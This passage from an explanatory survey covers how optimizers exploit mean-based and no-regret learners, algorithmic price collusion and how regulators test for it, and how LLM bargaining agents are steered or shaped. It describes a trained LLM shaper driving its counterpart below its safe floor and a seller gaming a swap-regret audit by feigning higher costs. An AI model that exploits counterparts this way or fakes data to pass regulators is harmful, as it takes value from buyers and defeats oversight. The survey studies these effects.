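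An optimizer that varies its play can still make a growing profit in two ways, which the paper calls *selection* and *movement*.

Selection exploits where the learner settles when several actions tie. Suppose the optimizer earns 2 for matching on Heads and 1/2 for matching on Tails, and still loses 1 for a mismatch. The Stackelberg value is 0, which the optimizer secures by playing Heads a third of the time. The learner's two actions tie against that mixture, so without noise the learner stays at 50–50. To be safe, however, the learner should also play Heads only a third of the time. Because it plays Heads more often than that, the optimizer can earn 1/2 on average from a round of Heads.

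Extra rounds of Heads push the learner toward Tails, so the optimizer has to ration them. As the learning rate falls, the same gap between the totals has less effect, the learner drifts back toward 50–50, and the optimizer can afford a few more. It mixes in extra Heads with probability

$$\varepsilon_t=c\left(\frac1{\eta_{t+1}}-\frac1{\eta_t}\right)$$

for some small constant $c$, which keeps the total push on the learner's probabilities below a fixed limit. The gain is of order $1/\eta_T$, and the optimizer doesn't need to know when the game will end. With $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$ and $c=0.11$, it adds about 110 rounds of Heads over a million rounds and earns about 1/4 from each, or 28 points. In ordinary matching pennies 50–50 is already the learner's safe mixture, so selection earns nothing.

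The counterpart can exploit the learner's movement with the same alternating plan as before. The plan gains on the order of $\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T$, provided the learner keeps reacting and the noise changes little from one round to the next. In matching pennies without noise, it wins about 1,000 points over a million rounds against a learner with $\eta_t=1/\sqrt{t+1}$.

How much noise changes these results depends on whether the errors accumulate. If each round brings a new error that replaces the last one, the falling rate shrinks it to nothing and both gains keep their order. If the errors add up, their sum grows like $\sqrt t$, and the outcome depends on how fast the rate falls:

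| Learning rate | Effect of accumulated errors on the learner | Where the learner settles among tied actions |
|---|---|---|
| falls faster than $1/\sqrt t$ | fades | an even mixture |
| falls like $1/\sqrt t$ | stays about the same | a random mixture |
| falls more slowly | grows | almost entirely on the action with the most favourable errors |

At the usual rate of $1/\sqrt t$, the optimizer can still gain on the order of $\sqrt T$. It can do so through selection if it can profit from the learner's average mixture, and through movement for common kinds of noise, including normally distributed errors.

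Noise makes a real difference when the rate falls more slowly. The learner is then usually so sure of one action that a single round doesn't move it. It reacts only when its noisy totals are within about $1/\eta_t$ of a tie, which happens with a probability of order $1/(\eta_t\sqrt t)$. When it does react, its probabilities shift by about $\eta_t$. The learning rate cancels, leaving an average gain of order $1/\sqrt t$ per round. In matching pennies, *Noise Shapes the Surplus* puts the total from alternating between 3/4 Heads and 1/4 Heads at about

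$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error that each round adds to the difference between the learner's totals. No plan fixed in advance can earn more than order $\sqrt T$ there.

Over a million rounds with a learning rate of $t^{-1/4}$, this plan earns about 5,300 points without noise and about 400 with $\sigma=1$. With the usual rate of $1/\sqrt t$, a learner without noise would lose only about 250 points to the same plan, so the noise mostly makes up for a badly chosen learning rate.

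Noise of this kind doesn't prevent linear gains either. Over a million rounds, errors of around 1 point per round that average zero add up to about 1,000 points. In the three-action game, Mid is hundreds of thousands of points behind for most of the second half, so the learner would keep playing Right despite the noise.

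## What resistance costs the learner, and when being steered helps

An optimizer can beat the Stackelberg value even when the learner has no external regret and would have done no better with another algorithm. In the three-action game, the optimizer earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, while the learner earned 0 and had no external regret. Against a learner it couldn't steer, the optimizer would have had several equally good commitments, each earning it 0, and whether the learner lost anything depends on which one it would have chosen. The learner would have earned 0 if the optimizer had played Top and Bottom equally often, and 100 if it had always played Top. The learner therefore lost at most 100 points from being steered, far less than the optimizer gained.

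Durmann and Kleber call mean-based learners "predictable" rather than necessarily "exploitable", partly because the learner's regret is low in this game and partly because committing to a known rule can help a player, as it helps a Stackelberg leader. But a learner with low regret can still be harmed. In the auction with 25 bids, the seller takes about 0.46 per round from a buyer whose items are worth 0.5 on average, so the buyer keeps at most 0.04. With a fixed price of 1/4, the buyer would have kept 0.25. A buyer with no external regret can still lose this much because regret is calculated with the seller's prices held fixed, while the seller would have charged a different buyer different prices.

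External regret does set a floor under the learner's payoff. In the long run, a no-regret learner earns at least

$$\min_{\alpha}\max_b u_L(\alpha,b)$$

per round, which is what it could secure against an opponent whose only aim was to hurt it. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* proves that no algorithm can guarantee more. The floor is 0 in the three-action game, where the learner can always play Right, and 0 in the auction, where the buyer can always bid 0. In both cases the optimizer pushed the learner down to the floor or close to it.

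### Contracts that leave both sides better off

Steering can also raise the learner's payoff. Suppose a project is worth 40 to the principal if it succeeds, and the agent has four levels of effort:

| Effort | Cost to the agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 0.5 | 1/8 |
| Medium | 12.5 | 1/2 |
| High | 30.5 | 1 |

The principal has to pay a share of 10% to get low effort, 80% to get medium effort and 90% to get high effort. It keeps an average of 4.5 per round at 10% and 4 at 80% or 90%, so the best fixed contract pays 10%. The agent then earns nothing after its costs.

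Against a mean-based agent, the best plan is a free-fall contract, which pays for a while and then stops. Over 900 rounds it works like this:

| Rounds | Agent's share | Effort | Principal earns | Agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–800 | 90% | High | 3,200 | 4,400 |
| 801–900 | 0 | Medium | 2,000 | −1,250 |
| Total | | | 5,200 | 3,150 |

The best fixed contract would have earned the principal 4,050 and the agent 0. A no-swap-regret agent would stop working soon after the pay ended, so the principal would offer it the fixed contract instead. The agent with the weaker guarantee ends up 3,150 better off than the no-swap-regret agent, even though it works without pay for 100 rounds.

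Both sides gain because high effort creates a surplus of 9.5 per round and low effort only 4.5. To get high effort under a fixed contract, the principal would have to raise the agent's payoff by more than the extra surplus, so it settles for low effort. If the principal can recover some of the money later through unpaid work, paying for high effort becomes worthwhile. In the auction, a fixed price of 1/4 already sells every item, and steering only moves money from the buyer to the seller.

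*Contracting with a Learning Agent* proves that such cases survive small changes to the payoffs. In the paper's family of examples with $n$ levels of effort, the best free-fall contract multiplies the total surplus by a factor of order $n$ and the agent's payoff by a factor of order $\log n$.

### Which algorithms are worth choosing

A learner usually doesn't know what kind of optimizer it will face. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* assumes that the learner knows its own payoffs but not the optimizer's. The learner commits to an algorithm, and the optimizer responds with the long-run plan that is best for itself, breaking ties in the learner's favour. One algorithm *dominates* another if it earns the learner at least as much per round against every optimizer and more against at least one. An algorithm is *Pareto-optimal* if no other algorithm dominates it.

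The paper compares algorithms by their *menus*. An algorithm's menu is the set of long-run records of joint play that an optimizer can bring about against it. Each record gives how often each pair of actions occurs, which is enough to work out both players' average payoffs. By choosing an algorithm, the learner offers the optimizer a menu, and the optimizer picks its favourite record from it.

All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, except in games with certain exact ties. This menu consists of records in which the learner best-responds to a fixed mixture, and averages of such records. Every no-regret algorithm's menu includes these records, because an optimizer can always play a fixed mixture and wait for the learner to respond. The menu of multiplicative weights often includes others as well, such as the half-and-half run in the three-action game.

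An extra record can't help the learner if it leaves the learner at its floor, the least that any no-regret algorithm could give it. Without that record on the menu, the optimizer would have to pick something at least as good for the learner. An extra record above the floor may help, as the free-fall contract with four levels of effort does. The paper proves that a no-regret algorithm whose menu has finitely many corners is Pareto-optimal exactly when it adds no records at the floor.

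Multiplicative weights fails this test in the earlier contract example with three levels of effort. After 1,200 rounds of that free-fall contract, the agent had earned 0, its floor. It would have saved 100 by not working in the second half, so this record is not on the no-swap-regret menu. Some other algorithm therefore dominates multiplicative weights for an agent with these payoffs. The same is true of the other follow-the-regularized-leader algorithms.

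The dominating algorithm is often not a no-swap-regret algorithm. It may keep the extra records that can help the learner and drop those at the floor. In the paper's construction, the optimizer uses its opening moves to signal which record it wants, and both players then follow a schedule that produces that record. If the optimizer departs from the schedule, the learner switches to a no-swap-regret algorithm for the rest of the game. A learner with a good guess about the optimizer's interests can add records that suit both players and still be safe if the guess is wrong.

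No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret one. No other menu fits strictly inside the no-swap-regret menu, so any algorithm with a different menu must allow some record that the no-swap-regret menu lacks. Suppose the optimizer's payoffs include the learner's payoff with the right weight. The optimizer then picks a record that is good for the learner from the no-swap-regret menu, but the extra record leads it to pick one that is worse for the learner from the other menu. The other algorithm therefore earns the learner less against this optimizer.

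However, Pareto-optimality is a weak reason to choose an algorithm, because infinitely many no-regret algorithms have it, and so do some risky ones. In the three-action game, always playing Mid is Pareto-optimal because the learner's best possible outcome is Mid against Bottom, yet a hostile optimizer could hold that learner to −1 per round. For games with private information or several moves, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result about low profile swap regret. If a learner's profile swap regret grows in proportion to $T$, there is some optimizer against which every algorithm with low profile swap regret would earn more.

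### The advantage of moving first

Low swap regret prevents the optimizer from earning more than the Stackelberg value, but an optimizer who earns that value can still leave the learner worse off. In Conitzer's two-action game, two no-swap-regret learners would settle on Up and Left. The row player does better by committing to a strategy, which roughly halves the column player's payoff.

Brown and colleagues ask when two players using no-swap-regret algorithms would both want to keep using them. Together the players approach a correlated equilibrium, but either one can get its Stackelberg value by abandoning learning. The pair of algorithms can therefore be stable only if some correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values.

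That is rare. In almost every game, each player has a unique best commitment, and the other player's response to it is a single action. A correlated equilibrium that gives both players their Stackelberg values must match both commitments and the responses to them. Each player then responds with a single action, so the outcome is a pure Nash equilibrium, a pair of single actions from which neither player would gain by deviating alone. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium, at least one player can therefore gain an amount proportional to $T$ by dropping its no-swap-regret algorithm. Zero-sum games are an exception because moving first brings no advantage. A pure Nash equilibrium doesn't guarantee stability, since Conitzer's game is unstable even though Up and Left is a pure Nash equilibrium.

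The player who switches needs to know the game well enough to find its best commitment. Brown and colleagues also give games where it is enough to make a simpler change, from a no-swap-regret algorithm to one that only has low external regret. Against a no-swap-regret learner, a player can never lose by making this change, and may gain.

### Regret and cooperation

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, low regret leads both players to a poor outcome even if neither is trying to steer the other. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses a version in which each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. Defecting therefore earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so every round of cooperation adds 1 to a player's external regret. Over a million rounds, the regret bound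 for multiplicative weights limits the learner to cooperating in about 0.7% of them.

The trouble is again that regret takes the opponent's play as given. Suppose that the opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous action. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner has these two options, among others:

| Learner's plan | Payoff if the opponent always cooperates | Payoff against tit for tat |
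|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Always defect | 4,000 | 1,003 |

A learner that always cooperates against tit for tat has external and swap regret of 1,000 each, even though always defecting would have earned it almost 2,000 less.

Even a small conflict of interest can have this effect. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two AI agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent earns the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own part is the worse one or 2 if the parts are equal. If both choose 7, they earn 9 each, but either could earn 10 by dropping to 6. Each has the same incentive to go one lower at every level above 0, and no-regret learners end up at 0, where they earn 2 each.

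Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose *repeated policy regret*, which takes the opponent's reactions into account. It treats a strategy as a sequence of rules that map the history of play to a choice. If $\sigma$ is the learner's strategy, $\rho$ is the opponent's, and $U_T(\sigma,\rho)$ is the learner's expected total payoff when the two meet, then

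$$\mathrm{RPReg}(T)=\max_{\sigma'\in\mathcal C}U_T(\sigma',\rho)-U_T(\sigma,\rho).$$

The alternative $\sigma'$ comes from a permitted set $\mathcal C$. The calculation keeps the opponent's rules fixed but replays the game from the beginning, so the opponent's actions can change. Against tit for tat, the best alternative to cooperating for 1,000 rounds is to defect only in the last one. Repeated policy regret is therefore 1, while external regret is 1,000.

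No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent might cooperate forever if the learner's first move is the one it secretly prefers, and defect forever otherwise. A learner that guesses wrong can never regain the opponent's cooperation. Liu and colleagues therefore limit how strongly events in the distant past can affect both the opponent's strategy and the alternatives in $\mathcal C$, and how much those alternatives can change over time. They prove that some limits of this kind are necessary.

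Even with these limits, finding a good strategy is a hard optimization problem, because a change in one rule alters the histories to which later rules respond. Liu and colleagues offer three algorithms:

- One relies on an outside solver for the hard problem.
- Another minimizes a simpler approximation to the regret.
- The last minimizes the regret itself, but only if opponents change their strategies slowly.

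If all players use such methods, they can learn certain subgame perfect equilibria of the repeated game, in which carrying out a threat or promise is rational after any history. In experiments on games such as the Stag Hunt, where two players do best by cooperating but each risks a loss if the other doesn't, the methods led to more cooperation and higher payoffs. But low repeated policy regret doesn't ensure cooperation. Two players who always defect have no repeated policy regret, since neither would react if the other changed strategy.

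A learner that takes reactions into account also responds to threats. Suppose an optimizer in the Prisoner's Dilemma defects whenever the learner has defected in the last ten rounds, and otherwise alternates between defecting and cooperating. The learner does best by cooperating in almost every round, which earns it 1.5 per round, while the optimizer earns 3.5. The Stackelberg value of the one-round game is 1, so by the usual definition the optimizer has manipulated the learner. The learner still earns more than the 1 per round it would get from mutual defection.

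### Testing pricing algorithms for swap regret

When the players are competing sellers, their cooperation harms buyers. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that regulators test the data from a seller's pricing algorithm for low swap regret, which they call calibrated regret. A seller passes if its prices were close to the best responses to market conditions. If both sellers in a market have vanishing swap regret, the average price approaches the competitive level.

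Low external regret would be too weak a standard. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, show that a rival can manipulate an algorithm that has only this guarantee into charging more than the competitive price.

A regulator can see what a seller charged and sold, but not what it would have sold at other prices. For the regulator to estimate sales at those prices, the seller's algorithm has to try them occasionally and record how likely it was to try each one. The original proposal aims for a test that any good algorithm can pass with only a small increase in regret, once its owner has adapted it to collect this data.

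The regulator may not know the seller's costs either. It can infer them in much the same way as Nekipelov and colleagues inferred what a click was worth to advertisers. Consider an invented seller whose data suggest the following:

| Price | Units sold per day | Daily profit if a unit costs $5 | Daily profit if a unit costs $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 60 | $240 | $120 |
| $10 | 40 | $200 | $120 |
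| $11 | 28 | $168 | $112 |

If the seller charges $10 and its true cost is $5, its regret for not charging $9 is $40 a day. If its true cost is $7, it has no regret. The regulator makes this comparison separately for each price the seller used.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* bases its test on *plausible* regret, the regret under the explanation most favourable to the seller. The regulator sets a target level and collects enough data that a seller with plausible regret of at least twice the target fails with high probability. The 2025 version uses *pessimistic* regret, the highest regret compatible with the data. Hartline and colleagues prove that their test is at least as permissive as any other that reliably fails sellers whose swap regret doesn't vanish.

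They also show that a seller can pass by pretending to have higher costs. The seller in the example could set its algorithm to maximize profit as though each unit cost $7. It would then charge $10 and show no regret, even though its true cost is $5.

Economists have often assumed that sellers can collude only by threatening to punish anyone who undercuts them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that high prices can arise without such threats. In its simplest model, two sellers with no costs compete for a buyer who will pay up to 1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. Competition would drive the price to almost 0. But prices can stay high if one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other draws its price at random from the same distribution every round, whatever the first seller does.

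The second seller, the optimizer, can randomize its price so that it exceeds $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for every $p$ between 0.37 and 1. It then charges exactly 1 in 37% of rounds and less in the others. If the learner charges $p$, it earns $p\times0.37/p=0.37$ on average, whichever price in this range it picks. With a slight adjustment, the optimizer can make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The learner then makes the sale whenever the optimizer charges 1, and the optimizer makes it in all other rounds. Each seller earns about 0.37 per round, so the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. This matches the lower limit on the price suggested by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' numerical evidence, which is $2/e$ of the monopoly level.

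Low swap regret doesn't protect the buyer here, because the optimizer earns its Stackelberg value while the learner best-responds. When one seller uses a no-swap-regret learner and the other uses a suitable fixed distribution, neither has any reason to change its method. In the same model, two mean-based learners would reach the competitive price, even though either could be manipulated in other games.

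The proposed test would still catch the optimizer if the regulator applied it to both sellers. While the learner charges just under 1, the optimizer could have made every sale by charging slightly less, so its regret is about 0.63 per round. Hartline accepts that a test that fails such a seller regulates more than deliberate collusion. A seller that leads prices upward on purpose looks the same in the data as one that charges too much out of ignorance, and he classes both as non-competitive.

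## Language-model agents that negotiate with each other

Companies already let agents built on large language models bargain, although these agents usually lack the explicit learning rule that a pricing algorithm has. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) gives two examples: Walmart's automated negotiation systems conclude binding contracts, and tools on Facebook Marketplace help sellers answer several interested buyers at once. Whether a counterpart could steer such an agent depends on which part of it reacts to past payoffs.

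### Where the learning happens

There are four candidates, and a "round" means something different for each:

| What adapts | One round is | Is it plausibly mean-based? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behaviour within a conversation | one exchange of offers | too few rounds for the condition to mean much |
| A memory of earlier deals | one finished deal | yes if the memory holds totals or averages, otherwise unclear |
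| The model's weights, through retraining | one update | only roughly |
| The deployer's choice of model | one deal | yes for some standard selection rules |

Within a conversation the weights stay fixed, and the model adapts only because its prompt contains the earlier messages. A long negotiation might run to 20 offers. With three options and 20 rounds, even multiplicative weights meets the mean-based condition only for a $\gamma$ of about 0.66. The condition would then let the learner play an option two thirds of the time even if that option trailed by 13 points out of a possible 20. Offers also earn nothing until a deal closes. A counterpart may get a very good price from a weak bargainer in one conversation, but it has no long record of payoffs to exploit.

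A memory that lasts from deal to deal provides such a record. In the buyer-seller games of *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), the history of completed negotiations is used as context for the next one. *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for trade negotiation, uses a more selective memory. It stores the counterpart, the terms, whether the parties signed and what happened afterwards. Before a new negotiation, it retrieves deals with relevant partners and products, ranks them by outcome and gives the agent short summaries.

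If an agent's memory holds only the average result of each tactic, the agent will probably behave like a mean-based learner. If the memory instead favours the best past deals, one excellent early deal can outweigh many poor ones, so a counterpart might need only a single generous deal as bait. Agents can also carry over more than payoffs. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same group of agents plays a series of negotiation games and votes on every proposal, so trust formed in one game can affect votes in the next.

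Retraining changes the model's weights. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* trains sellers by reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if it led to a good outcome. Rewards accumulate in the model's weights, much as they do in the multiplicative weights algorithm. But in the basic form of reinforcement learning used here, the average adjustment is proportional to the action's current probability. For the same advantage over the average, an action the model plays 1% of the time gets a fiftieth of the adjustment it would get at 50%. The model can therefore keep avoiding an action long after the action's total reward has recovered, which a mean-based learner would not do.

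The models may also stay fixed while their deployer learns. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) studies deployers who choose a model to play for them each round and update that choice based on the results. If a deployer used EXP3 to choose, the theorems about mean-based learners would apply directly, given enough rounds.

### How language models learn in repeated games

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, measured the regret of GPT-4, GPT-4o and several weaker models. In each round, the prompt listed the loss from every action in every earlier round, and the model output a probability for each action. The tests included random and steadily changing losses, six standard games with 20 runs each, and 100 random games with three or four players. In most tests, regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In the games, it was often lower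 than the regret of standard algorithms.

Regret can grow more slowly than the number of rounds and still grow quite fast. In runs of 500 rounds with random costs, where GPT-4o was given only each action's total cost, its regret grew roughly as $t^{0.85}$, compared with $t^{0.60}$ for follow-the-regularized-leader. Making a game ten times longer reduces regret per round by about 29% at the first rate and 60% at the second.

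The models did badly against an adversary that reacted to them. Each round, it assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions the model was more likely to choose, and 0 to the other. A model that always puts 80% on one action loses an average of 8 per round, while the better fixed action loses an average of at most 5. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, Park and colleagues could not rule out regret that grows in proportion to $T$. The no-regret guarantee is meant to cover this kind of opponent, so these models were not no-regret learners in the strict sense.

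It is harder to tell whether the models were mean-based. They explained their choices by referring to the sum or average of past payoffs, and added some randomness, as follow-the-perturbed-leader does. But when two actions alternated between high and low losses, GPT-4 noticed the pattern and predicted which would have the low loss next. This doesn't violate the mean-based condition, because the two actions' total losses never differed by more than a few points. In another test, the actions alternated for a while, and then one of them had high losses in every round until round 500. GPT-4 beat the standard algorithms when it saw every past round, but did much worse than they did when it saw only the totals.

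*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people at rock-paper-scissors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 bots. An earlier study had recorded 411 people playing the same bots. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against bots with fixed habits, probably because they found the habits sooner. GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. In a similar ten-round test a few years earlier, GPT-3.5 had played no better than chance and GPT-4 had played worse than people, so results of this kind go out of date quickly.

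Wang and colleagues then used an AI system to search for short programs that predict each player's next move. The programs for people, the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 keep 27 values, one for each combination of both players' last moves and the next move, and they give older rewards less weight. A mean-based learner needs only three totals and weights all rewards equally. The programs also forecast the opponent's next move. For people and GPT OSS 120B, the forecast uses only how often the opponent has made each move, while the other models' forecasts also use recent play.

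A program can predict a model's moves well without describing how the model chooses them. If the programs are roughly right about how the models choose, the half-and-half schedule should work less well on the stronger models, because the first half of the game would fade from their records. An optimizer might do better with another plan, such as setting up a pattern, waiting for the model to exploit it and then breaking it. None of the programs accounts for an opponent that models the player in return, and all the players generally won less often against bots that adapted.

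In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined the internal activity of three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one experiment, the models played two-action games against an opponent with a fixed random strategy. A linear probe, a simple statistical tool, could extract a good estimate of that strategy from a model's internal activity, but the models made poor use of this information. Playing the best response to the estimate would have raised their payoff in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play.

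The models also reacted less to new evidence as a game went on. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in a model's internal estimates with the change that probability theory prescribes. By round 10 of the two-action games, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial level. In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were easier to decode than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could cooperate early, cheat in the middle and cooperate again near the end. Their experiment measured what the model remembered and did not test this plan. The plan relies on a different weakness from that of a mean-based learner, which would count the middle rounds in full.

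Some behaviour fits no learning rule very well. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in English and Vietnamese, with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10. Cooperation varied with the stakes and the language, although neither changes which action is better. The models also defected more often toward the end, which could reflect learning or a response to the game's approaching end.

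### Training an agent to shape its counterpart

The optimizers in earlier sections planned around a known learning rule, but an agent can also discover by trial and error how to influence another agent's learning. This is called *opponent shaping*. LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, calculates how an agent's behaviour will change the other agent's next update. LOLA agents playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other learned tit for tat. But LOLA requires the other agent's learning rule and accounts for only one update. M-FOS (2022) avoids both problems by treating a whole series of games, with the opponent learning in between, as one long game. SHAPER (2024) does this with a single, simpler network.

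Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, adapted opponent shaping to language models. Both players start from gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, and play episodes of 20 rounds, answering with a single letter in each round. The ordinary learner sees the rules and the previous round, and it retrains after every episode to raise its score. The shaper also sees how often each outcome has occurred so far. It retrains only once every five episodes, using its total payoff over all 100 rounds, so it is also rewarded for effects on the learner that take several episodes to appear.

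Three of the games involve conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as before, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 4 for a lone defector. Matching pennies pays 1 or −1. In Chicken, two drivers who swerve get 2 each, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 3 and leaves the other with 1, and both get −5 if they crash. After training, the average payoffs per round were as follows:

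| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its counterpart | Stackelberg value | Counterpart's floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the payoffs of a single round. The floor is the payoff a no-regret learner can guarantee in the long run against any opponent.

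In Chicken, the shaper earned no more than its Stackelberg value. It reached that value by committing early in training to go straight, which forced the other player to swerve. This was a first-mover advantage, and a perfectly rational counterpart would have done no better.

In the other two games, by contrast, the counterpart ended up far below its floor. It could have earned at least 1 per round in the Prisoner's Dilemma by always defecting. In matching pennies, the two outcomes that favoured the shaper occurred equally often, so the counterpart could have broken even by always playing Heads. No threat could have made it worthwhile to accept so little. The counterpart failed to learn, and its external regret was about 1 per round in both games.

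In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held at that level while the counterpart kept cooperating, and finally withdrew nearly all its cooperation. By then the counterpart hardly ever defected, so its training data contained few examples of what defecting would earn. This may explain why the counterpart never recovered, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

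Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone gave the shaper its advantage by letting one ordinary learner see a count of past outcomes within each episode. Its results did not improve in the Prisoner's Dilemma or matching pennies. In Chicken it averaged 2.60, but this fell to 1.00 when relabelling the actions gave the opponent different starting habits. Shapers trained against opponents with various starting habits succeeded every time.

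Shaping helped both players in two other settings. In the Stag Hunt, players get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if they both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. Two ordinary learners settled on hares in 90% of runs and averaged 1.30, but a shaper and its counterpart both averaged 3.96. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation paid the shaper 6 instead of 3, the shaper averaged 5.88 and its counterpart 2.86, compared with 1 each for two ordinary learners. The shaper always pursued its own score, so the counterpart gained only when the payoffs made cooperation worthwhile for the shaper.

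The games were tiny and involved no conversation, and the model had about two billion parameters. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models are harder to shape or better at shaping others.

### Skill and exploitation in bargaining experiments

An agent that consistently gets better prices than another may be exploiting how the other learns, or it may just be the better bargainer. Researchers could test this by erasing the losing agent's memory before every deal. The advantage would disappear if it came from exploiting that agent's learning, but not if it came from skill.

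Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how a model's skill affects the prices it negotiates. In December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel markets run only for the study, the company gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. Opus earned $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. It sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Haiku got worse prices even though there was no repeated game for a counterpart to plan around.

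*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found weaknesses that a business could exploit the first time it deals with a customer's agent. In its simulated market, agents for up to 100 customers search among 300 businesses, ask questions and place orders. All the models tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as better quality. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. To profit from these biases, a business needs to know about them but does not have to influence what the agent learns.

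Several other experiments deliberately exclude learning. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests negotiators against a simulated counterpart with fixed behaviour. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain bargaining with a theoretical benchmark in which rational parties agree within two rounds. It finds that more capable models create more value and accept fewer contracts that leave them worse off. Instructions have less consistent effects. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which warm prompts did well and dominant ones claimed more value within agreements. In Anthropic's market, however, aggressive instructions made no significant difference.

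In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), bargaining agents often worked out early what the other side wanted but did not use this to trade concessions, a gap much like the one Sobotka and colleagues found in simple games. Opening offers shaped the results more than any plan across several turns did. A template that made agents plan what to give and what to ask for did not remove the problem.

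*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) comes closer to exploitation of learning. An agent runs a simulated business for a year and bargains repeatedly with the same suppliers. Each supplier has a secret minimum price that stays the same between negotiations, so the lowest price the agent has obtained from a supplier is an upper limit on that minimum. A sensible agent opens the next negotiation at or below this price. But some suppliers are fraudulent and inflate their minimums, so an agent that relies on its own record with them will tend to overpay. It can protect itself by comparing suppliers. Because the fraud is built into the simulation, it is not evidence that a strategic agent would discover such a plan itself.

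### A supplier that stops paying a rebate

In a hypothetical example, a supplier deals with the same buyer for 100 weeks. Each week the buyer's agent orders zero, one or two pallets. The first pallet is worth $100 to the buyer and the second $70, and each costs the supplier $30. The list price is $130, less a rebate that the supplier announces only after the order. The agent can then work out what each order size would have earned.

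If the rebate is always $60, a pallet costs $70 and the agent orders two. The supplier can add a few cents to the rebate to break the tie. The supplier earns $80 a week, or $8,000 in total, and the buyer gains $3,000. No other constant rebate earns the supplier more, so $8,000 is the Stackelberg benchmark.

Suppose instead that the supplier pays the $60 rebate for 50 weeks and then stops:

| | No pallets | One pallet | Two pallets |
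|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's totals after week 50 | 0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Change per week after that | 0 | −$30 | −$90 |

An agent that follows its totals drops to one pallet and keeps ordering it until week 100, although it now pays $30 more than the pallet is worth. The supplier earns $4,000 in the first half and $5,000 in the second. Other kinds of agent fare differently against the same plan:

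| How the agent chooses | What it orders after week 50 | Supplier earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up all past weeks | one pallet throughout | $9,000 | $0 |
| Averages the last ten weeks | one pallet for about six weeks, then none | about $4,600 | about $1,300 |
| Keeps a separate record for each order size, as the Blum–Mansour learner does | nothing from about week 55 | about $4,500 | about $1,300 |
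| Retrains every 25 weeks on all past deals, with no changes in between | two pallets until week 75, then one | $11,500 | −$1,500 |

(Ties could shift these figures by a week or two. The copies in the Blum–Mansour learner follow the leader, as in the earlier example, and the retrained agent starts out ordering two pallets.)

Retraining is the worst case here because the agent's behaviour doesn't change between updates. The supplier can raise the price just after an update and sell two pallets a week at $130 until the next one.

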